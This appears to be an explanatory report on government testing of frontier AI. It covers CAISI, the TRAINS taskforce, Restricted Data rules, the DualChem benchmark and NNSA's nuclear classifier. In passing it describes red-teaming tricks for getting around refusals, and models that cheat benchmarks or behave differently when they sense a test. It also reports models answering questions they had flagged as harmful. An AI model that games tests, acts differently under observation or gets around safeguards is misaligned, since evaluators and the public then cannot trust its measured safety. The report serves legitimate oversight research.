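# Institutional models for government testing of advanced AI systems

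## What it means for a government to test an AI system

When a government tests an AI system, a public agency or an organization acting on its behalf measures what the system can do and how it behaves. Most of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and complete long computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help people break into a hospital's network or make a weapon. Developers test for such dangers before they release a model. Governments test as well, partly because developers have a commercial interest in the results and partly because governments hold some of the knowledge that testing requires.

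Government testing of AI systems is a recent practice. In November 2024 a group of governments formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By July 2026 its members were the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

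### Benchmarks, red teams and uplift studies

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The term covers methods that answer quite different questions. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software and exploit it by writing code that takes over the machine or reads protected data.

The cheapest approach is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The testers collect, say, a hundred programs with known flaws and hide a string of characters in each, where only a working exploit can reach it. They give the model each program, and a script checks whether the model returns the right string. The testers can then compare the model's score, such as 40 out of 100, with that of an older model or a human specialist. NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends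 such tests particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, and adds that they cannot meet every objective.

A score of this kind can mislead in several ways. The test programs may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have found a solution file left in the test environment, or looked up the answer online. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes both kinds of cheating as common problems. It also covers models that behave differently when the input suggests they are being tested, and benchmarks on which all the leading models score too high to be told apart.

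Test results also depend on how testers combine repeated tries. Models can respond differently to the same request, so testers run each task several times. If a model exploits a certain flaw in one try out of ten, its average success rate is 10%, but the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The lower figure matters to a company that wants the model for routine security work, while the higher one matters to an agency worried about attackers, who can often keep trying until something works. The Network asks evaluators to record how they combined the results, because the choice changes what the test measures.

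In red teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to draw harmful output from a system. Axios described this in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) as testing a system by trying to break it. In the software example, the red team takes the version that the public will use, which the developer has trained to refuse requests for attack code, and tries to get the code anyway. One member might pose as the owner of the program; another might split the request into pieces that look harmless. The team reports which tricks worked and how much effort each took. If it finds none, other experts, or the same ones with more time, might still succeed.

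An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available help, such as an internet search. The testers recruit volunteers of similar skill, divide them at random, and give everyone the same flawed programs and the same number of hours, but only one group gets the model. If 30% of that group produce a working exploit and 20% of the other group do, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model may do well on a benchmark but provide little uplift because free tools already find the same flaws. A weaker model may still help a beginner complete the one step that would have stopped him. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks because they need enough human volunteers to show that a difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

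### Testing ability and testing safeguards

Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or running a filter that blocks certain answers. They complicate any test of ability because a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero.

A model that could exploit 60 of the hundred flawed programs but refuses four in five requests will score about 12 if its refusals fall evenly across the tasks. That score doesn't show whether the model is bad at hacking or is capable but mostly refuses, and the two cases call for different responses. A weak model is harmless in this respect whatever a user does to it, but a capable one is safe only while its safeguards hold. A user who gets around them, or a thief who copies the model and retrains it, could use it to exploit nearly all 60 programs.

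Testers therefore need two versions of the model. They need a reduced-safeguard model, whose refusals and filters the developer has weakened or removed, to test ability. They also need good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated tries to bring out the model's full ability, because a clumsy test will understate ability even when the model never refuses. They need the version that customers will get, with every safeguard switched on, to test the safeguards. The Network tells evaluators to record which version they tested and to justify the choice.

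When a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, testers can remove the safeguards themselves. With a closed model, only the developer can supply a version with reduced safeguards, and this is a sensitive request because that version is more dangerous than the product on sale. NIST reported in May 2026 that American developers frequently provide such versions to CAISI. Pre-deployment testing also needs the developer's cooperation, because nobody outside the company has the model yet.

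### Why the work calls for specialised agencies

Software flaws are a comparatively easy subject to test an AI system on, because any competent security firm can run the exploit on a spare machine and see whether it works. In other fields, only a few people in government may be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Some of an AI model's answers are hard to check because the test requires physical experiments. Only a laboratory can finally settle whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and few laboratories can do such work safely or legally. Answers about nuclear materials are even harder to test. *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a U.S. Department of Energy booklet for officials who review documents, describes the methods for producing weapon fuels as costly and elaborate, and no AI company will build a uranium plant to check a model's answer. An agency that already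 has the facilities, or records from earlier experiments, can judge the answer without repeating the work.

Evaluators may also know too little about the attackers. A benchmark of a hundred flawed programs is a poor test if the intruders a government worries about attack different software, or if they find the flaws easily and get stuck at a later stage. When a benchmark relates only indirectly to the real concern, the Network advises evaluators to draw on threat models (accounts of who might do what harm, and how) and on subject experts. Intelligence services have the best threat models for foreign espionage, but they cannot publish them without revealing how they got their information. This is one reason CAISI convenes a taskforce with members from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and other agencies.

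In some fields, the correct answers are secret. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, and the law governing them shapes much of what any American tester can do.

### Classification and Restricted Data

The United States sorts classified information into three levels by how much harm its disclosure would do. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines these levels for nuclear information. Information is Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Confidential if disclosure would bring undue risk to the common defence. A security clearance is an official finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person may see information up to a given level. The holder must also have a need to know the particular item.

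Officials classify most American secrets under a presidential executive order, but nuclear weapons information has its own statute. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has since removed from the category. Other secrets are declassified on a set date or event unless someone exempts them, but Restricted Data is never declassified automatically, and only Energy Department reviewers can declassify a document that contains it. Outside the Defense Department, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, a Q clearance gives access to Restricted Data at every level, and an L clearance gives access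 only to Restricted Data classified as Confidential, though it covers other national security information up to Secret.

Unlike ordinary classification, the Restricted Data category can cover information that a private party produced without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify such information, and the Energy Department must then give public notice. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. The Code of Federal Regulations applies these rules to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that might be Restricted Data. On its face, that could include a company whose model writes out a workable weapon design, although it is arguable whether a company "generates" what its model produces for a customer.

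Suppose a developer asks its own model how to design a nuclear weapon and gets several confident pages in reply. The company's physicists can check the parts that cover basic science, the properties of uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions, and general descriptions of production processes, because the regulation presumes that this information is unclassified. But the danger of the answer depends on matters such as detailed designs, the behaviour of materials inside a nuclear explosion, and the critical steps in making the fuel. The regulation presumes that these are Restricted Data, so employees without a clearance have nothing to compare those parts of the answer with.

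Hiring a cleared weapons expert does not solve the problem, because the expert's marks on a model's answers may be as sensitive as the answer key. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, since their comments could do more harm than the original text. That rule concerns published material, but the same reasoning applies to a model's output, where an expert's confirmation would turn one guess among many into a design secret. The U.S. Department of Energy similarly warns that when American experts analyse a foreign weapons programme, even "a simple statement on the viability of the design" can be enough to make the analysis Restricted Data.

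Cleared government staff therefore do the marking in a secure setting, and must afterwards work out how much they can tell the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described one such exchange with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA kept some information classified but gave the company a list of warning signs to look for, written at a level its staff were allowed to see.

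### The legal instruments

Staff with security clearances can do little testing without access to a model. The legal instruments that give agencies access to models, and to the people and data needed to test them, vary widely in strength.

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. Usually neither side can enforce it in court, and either can withdraw. Even so, the memoranda listed in NIST's March 2026 briefing, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, provide for access to models before and after release and for the confidential exchange of results. They also waive the developers' terms of service so that government testers may attack a model's safeguards without breach of contract.

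A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a firmer arrangement. It is a contract that federal law allows a government laboratory and an outside partner to use to pool staff, equipment and data. Any payment must go from the partner to the laboratory. CAISI uses CRADAs, along with simpler agreements for transferring data, mainly to obtain test material. Its partners include METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research institute RAND. NIST lists access to private benchmarks among the benefits of these agreements.

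In a staff secondment, one organisation lends an employee to another for some months or years, usually without ending the original employment. For example, a weapons scientist can work in a testing centre and later go back. This helps an agency that cannot hire enough experts, but it does not give the agency a right to access anyone's AI model.

A government can also rely on an institution outside the civil service. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is a non-profit or university body, or sometimes a unit of a company, that works for a government sponsor under limits on what it may do for others. The limits matter because the centre sees government and company secrets that a competitor would want. Most of the national laboratories, which the Energy Department owns and contractors generally run, are FFRDCs. Sponsorship gives the government lasting expertise and secure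 buildings, but the laboratory still needs someone to provide the model.

Only a statute can require an unwilling developer to give the government access to a model for testing. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order without statutory authority cannot ordinarily impose duties on private companies. A statute can also set penalties and require a developer to wait for the test results before releasing the model. But the legislature has to define in advance which models the duty covers, and that definition may be out of date before the first test.

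### Five questions about any testing arrangement

Arrangements that look alike on an organisation chart can work very differently, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Where does the tester sit? A measurement agency, an intelligence service and a regulator know different things and answer to different superiors. A developer may be open with an agency that only measures and guarded with one that can fine it.

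2. What entitles the tester to access? Under a voluntary agreement the developer can influence which model it hands over, when, and with which safeguards removed. A legal power changes that bargain, though a tester with such a power still depends on the developer's engineers to make a complicated system run properly.

3. Who owns the tests? A developer that has the questions can train on them, even by accident. Some testers therefore use sequestered data, material that they keep secret from developers. A new NIST programme that tests models on unseen data works on this principle, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy has its own cost, since outsiders cannot check whether a hidden test is any good.

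4. Who decides on the result? Measuring a danger and acting on it are separate jobs. NIST has no regulatory power over AI, so when its centre finds a dangerous ability, the choice to delay a release, add safeguards or do nothing belongs to the developer unless some other authority steps in.

5. Who may see the result? The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, and other agencies may need it to prepare their defences. NIST makes the distribution of findings to national security agencies one of the goals of CAISI's taskforce. The public may get a summary or nothing at all, and where the subject is nuclear weapons, the developer itself may never see how the testers marked its model's answers.

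## The Commerce Department's testing centre and its interagency taskforce

The Commerce Department created its AI testing centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It began as the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report refers to the office as CAISI throughout.

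In this arrangement NIST, a civilian measurement agency, deals with the companies and borrows specialists from the rest of the government. Companies may be more open with an office that cannot fine them, but NIST has no special knowledge of nerve agents or foreign hackers, so it depends on other agencies to lend their experts. The arrangement also depends on somebody with authority paying attention to the results.

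### The first agreements

On 29 August 2024 the centre announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provide for access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The centre planned to work with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

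Neither memorandum is legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). NIST's announcement also did not specify which models count as major, so a developer that withheld a model from testing, or handed it over only a few days before release, would face no legal penalty. Companies still have reasons to take part. Government experts can test for dangers that a company's own staff lack the security clearances to assess, and leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.

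### The division of labour in the 2024 memorandum

Two months later, President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 divided the testing among several agencies (White House, 2024). It made CAISI the government's main point of contact for developers and gave it the lead in unclassified testing before release. These tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department, which controls Restricted Data. Agencies with the relevant secrets were to run classified tests alongside CAISI's work.

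| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, if developers cooperate | 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security Department and CAISI | Draw up a plan for classified chemical and biological tests | 210 days |
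| Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for those tests | 270 days |

All of these deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025.

Any agency that tested a model had to send CAISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If CAISI or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer and pass on the government's recommendations. This would spare the company conflicting advice from several departments. At least once a year, CAISI also had to report to the President, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found, whether any problem needed fixing, and whether the test methods were good enough.

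CAISI had no part in testing models that the government was buying for its own national security work. Each agency had to decide for itself whether a model was suitable for that work.

The White House asked for safeguards on chemical and biological tests so that nobody would mistake the tests for the development of offensive weapons. A secret government project on how AI could help someone make a pathogen might easily look like a weapons programme to another country.

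### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI needed a regular way to bring these agencies together. On 20 November 2024 it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from four departments besides Commerce:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
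- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Homeland Security Department, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health, which belong to the Department of Health and Human Services

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They develop test methods and benchmarks together, assess national security risks and run joint red-teaming exercises. Their work covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

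The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, sent two researchers: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja described the taskforce as an opportunity for AI safety experts to evaluate models before developers deploy them. Taskforce members bring their own expertise, equipment and resources, so CAISI gets people it could not easily hire but has to rely on what other agencies can spare.

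### The new mission of June 2025

When Lutnick renamed the centre, he complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* nevertheless kept much of the earlier arrangement. CAISI would remain the main contact for industry, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would continue to work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

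The range of risks CAISI was to test for changed more. Under Biden's memorandum, its tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He also gave it a large new task concerning foreign systems. CAISI would compare American models with adversaries' models, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control or misuse a system) and covert foreign influence.

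Lutnick also asked CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This advocacy role fits poorly with measurement, because it gives foreign regulators some reason to doubt that a favourable CAISI report on an American model is impartial.

CAISI continued testing even though observers had expected it to shift from safety to accelerating AI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

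### New agreements and the end of the 2024 memorandum

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. By then CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements.

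Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

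Trump did not address the new memorandum to the Commerce Secretary, and its public text contains no role for CAISI. He gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. He also directed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. Companies can therefore work with the government through more than one agency, although Trump told the agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry when practicable. He ordered a classified annex as well, which could contain further instructions.

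CAISI could continue testing because Lutnick's instructions and the companies' agreements did not come from the 2024 memorandum. But it lost the presidential order that required other agencies to send it their results within 30 days. A Commerce Secretary has no authority to give the NSA or the Energy Department such an order. NIST had also presented TRAINS as a way to carry out the memorandum, so the taskforce now depends more on its members' goodwill.

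### How an evaluation runs

If a developer is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at chemistry, CAISI may ask to test it, or the developer may offer it for testing. Because the agreement is voluntary, the developer can refuse a request from CAISI.

If the developer agrees, it gives CAISI access before release, after release, or both. Testing before release leaves time to fix problems, but the developer may still be changing the model, so customers may receive a different version. Testing after release covers the actual product, but people may already have misused it by then.

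CAISI next tests the model's abilities on a version with reduced or no safeguards, and tests the safeguards on the version intended for customers. If the less restricted version answers a chemistry question correctly and the customer version refuses to answer it, the safeguards worked in that case.

Experts from other agencies may then take part, and members of TRAINS regularly provide feedback. For example, chemists from a national laboratory could explain which steps in making a nerve agent amateurs usually fail at, so that the test focuses on those. Without their advice, CAISI might instead measure the model's textbook knowledge.

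The agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments because some test questions are too sensitive to leave a secure building. A question about one step in making a weapon may reveal that the step is difficult, or that the government knows of a way around it. If a tester typed that question into a model on the company's ordinary servers, an employee without a clearance might be able to read it.

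Bringing the model to the secret material is often the safest course. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Energy Department was to establish the technical and legal means to move companies' models quickly and securely to its own facilities for tests of nuclear risks. The developer then has to trust the government with the model, one of the developer's most valuable trade secrets, and the government decides how much of the result it can disclose to the developer.

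Finally, CAISI tells the developer what the testers found, and the developer decides how to respond. Under Biden's memorandum, CAISI was to give feedback before release and share it with the national security adviser. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements".

This process is harder when CAISI tests an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on a computer. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the example of booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight and could miss a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step the agent took. There is no standard process for such tests yet.

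### Published evaluations

CAISI has published at least two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared on 30 September 2025, and an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, cited both in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). He credited the first with finding significant security vulnerabilities and the second with showing how leading Chinese models compare with American ones.

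These evaluations required less cooperation than testing an unreleased American model would. Budd describes the DeepSeek models as open-source, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with the developer or a promise of confidentiality.

Published evaluations of foreign models can help companies decide what software to use. But CAISI also has instructions to enhance American innovation, so an unfavourable report on a Chinese competitor suits its mission. To judge whether the comparison was fair, readers need to know the tasks, the settings and which American models were included.

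### DualChem and outside help with tests

CAISI can rely on outside partners for some of its tests. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Scale AI, which builds tests and testing systems for public and private clients. The partnership is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), and its first benchmark, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark's design and main results.

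DualChem has 600 questions on subjects that include molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many older benchmarks contain openly harmful requests, which a model can easily learn to recognise, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, someone might ask how to synthesise a protein to make either a useful material or a dangerous one.

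Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best answered about 400 of the 600 questions correctly, or roughly 67%. Scale also compared the models' assessments of each question's seriousness with experts' judgements, and found significant variation. Even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often when the reverse was true, but they found no such pattern. Madhu Sehwag, the research lead at Scale, said she was most surprised that the models would answer questions they had flagged.

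These results concern both ability and safeguards. Sehwag said that the team also wanted to know how much a language model could help a novice, but only an uplift study with human volunteers could measure that. A score of 67% also does not show which questions the model got wrong. A person following its instructions might complete several easy steps and then fail at the critical one.

In the partnership, Scale contributed its experience in writing tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring agencies together. Scale asked where in national security it should begin, and the government chose chemistry. Scale kept the test questions secret from developers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must analyse the results and decide policy, but that his company could build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

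This is an attractive way for a small office to get more tests. But an unpaid partner needs a reason to do the work, and Scale has an evident interest in more government business. Scale also has private clients. If they include developers whose models are in the test, how useful the secret questions are depends on how well Scale keeps them from those developers.

### The order to stop publishing

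On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The order created a separate, classified process for measuring cyber capability. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relies on unnamed sources.

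The instruction came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a case for secrecy, since an attacker could use a detailed report on what a model can do to decide which model to choose and what to ask it. But some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

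Budd objected on 26 June in his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the NSA's role in protecting American systems and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd's office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

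He asked only that the White House let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would allow it to withhold dangerous details. Completely halting a report on a model that anyone can download is hard to justify, because attackers can test the model themselves.

CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research as of an Associated Press report on 8 November. Scale published DualChem in the meantime, so a company could release results from a government partnership while the government's own testing office was not releasing its evaluations.

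### Directors, money and influence

CAISI also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the post for four days before the White House removed him. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling the post.

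CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year. Transformer puts its actual funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Estimates of the gap with UK AISI therefore differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer uses the $15 million figure and calculates that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

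The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's present functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A statute would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish CAISI. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license the private organisations that audit models, but its supporters had not introduced it by July.

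More money alone would not make officials listen to CAISI. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other people close to the President had more influence.

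Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CAISI may have reported problems privately or in a classified setting, and a developer's document would not necessarily mention them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did while CAISI publishes nothing.

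The spread of private testing has also made CAISI's position less certain. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked in the Associated Press report what role remains for government testers if companies also hire outside evaluators. A company can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Companies also give CAISI access voluntarily, but CAISI can bring in people with security clearances and take its findings to other agencies, which a private evaluator cannot readily do.

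### Supervision from the White House

In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage CAISI. The Associated Press later described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

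Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. They have a concrete reason for concern, because Cairncross, one of the officials reported to have stopped CAISI's publications, would now supervise some of its leaders. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also argues that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security question for the executive to decide in secret, which sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

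Supporters expect the move to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The dispute over Mythos and Fable partly supports this view, because CAISI had relevant technical knowledge and its independence from the White House did not help get that knowledge used.

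CAISI was not well protected before the move, either. No statute defined its functions, the White House had removed a director, and officials had stopped its reports. Its most valuable independence was the freedom to publish results that the administration or a company might dislike, and it lost that freedom in June. If only its supervisors now see its findings, neither Congress nor outside researchers can tell whether those supervisors have ignored or softened them.

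It is also uncertain whether Kratsios and Cairncross can give CAISI the influence it lacks. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and report directly to him and Wiles. According to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They do not include Kratsios, Cairncross or anyone from the Commerce Department. Even if CAISI's leaders moved into the White House, another group there might still make the decisions.

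## The nuclear weapons agency and tests for nuclear knowledge

CAISI has to borrow nuclear specialists from the Energy Department, but the department also tests models itself. NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, four months before CAISI signed its first agreements with developers. NNSA could check a model's answers against Restricted Data, but it needed a way to give useful results to a company whose staff are not allowed to see that data.

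The solution was a list of warning signs that NNSA could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones, which it runs on its own systems.

### Red teaming in a top secret environment

NNSA started with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios reported in November 2024 that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. NNSA's testers looked for ways someone could misuse the model, for example to develop a weapon.

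The partners planned to run the pilot until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had already released that model in June 2024, so the release did not depend on the result.

Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, so the public does not know whether Claude ever produced sensitive information about nuclear weapons or whether any such information would have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic said it would share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

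### From secret judgements to a list of warning signs

After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a set of shareable indicators for distinguishing conversations about weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

An indicator of this kind describes a suspicious conversation, whereas an answer key would contain the secret itself. Similarly, customs officers ask exporters to report unusual orders for a certain kind of pump without telling them which foreign programme is short of pumps or why it needs them. Anthropic has described NNSA's list but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell how specific the indicators are.

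Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, and the partners then had to check that it worked. NNSA could not hand over classified examples, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. They used synthetic prompts, which are written for a test rather than taken from real conversations. Anthropic describes a cycle with four steps:

1. NNSA supplied example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless.
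3. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier before the next round.

A label of "harmful" or "harmless" reveals much less than an expert's marks on a weapon design, but it can still reveal sensitive details. If two prompts differ only in the material they mention, and NNSA labels only one harmful, the company learns that the material matters. NNSA therefore has a reason to keep the finest distinctions out of a shared test, and those may be the hardest for a classifier to get right.

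Because the classifier runs on Anthropic's side, NNSA does not have to read customers' conversations. Anthropic reviews the flagged conversations itself.

### The published test

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. In preliminary testing, it detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labeled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

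The test used more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic did not say how many were harmless, but its percentages allow an estimate. The classifier's only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. For a total of 300 prompts, that would mean about 220 harmful prompts, 80 harmless ones and 11 misses.

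Eighty harmless prompts is a small sample for a claim of no false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags a share p of all harmless prompts, the chance that it makes no mistake on n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one mistake. For small error rates the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With n = 80, the bound is about 3/80, or 3.75%.

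At that rate, a company that screened a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 37,500 of them. If the same day's traffic included 20 harmful conversations, the classifier would catch about 19, and a reviewer would find one real case in roughly 2,000 flags. The actual false positive rate may be far lower, but a test with 80 harmless prompts can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the classifier wrongly flags no more than 100 conversations in a million, Anthropic would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error.

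The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations. Most chatbot users never mention anything nuclear, and their conversations should be easier to classify than a question about reactor fuel. But real conversations about nuclear matters can be harder to classify than invented ones. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless with a second tool, which takes in more context by summarising several flagged conversations together.

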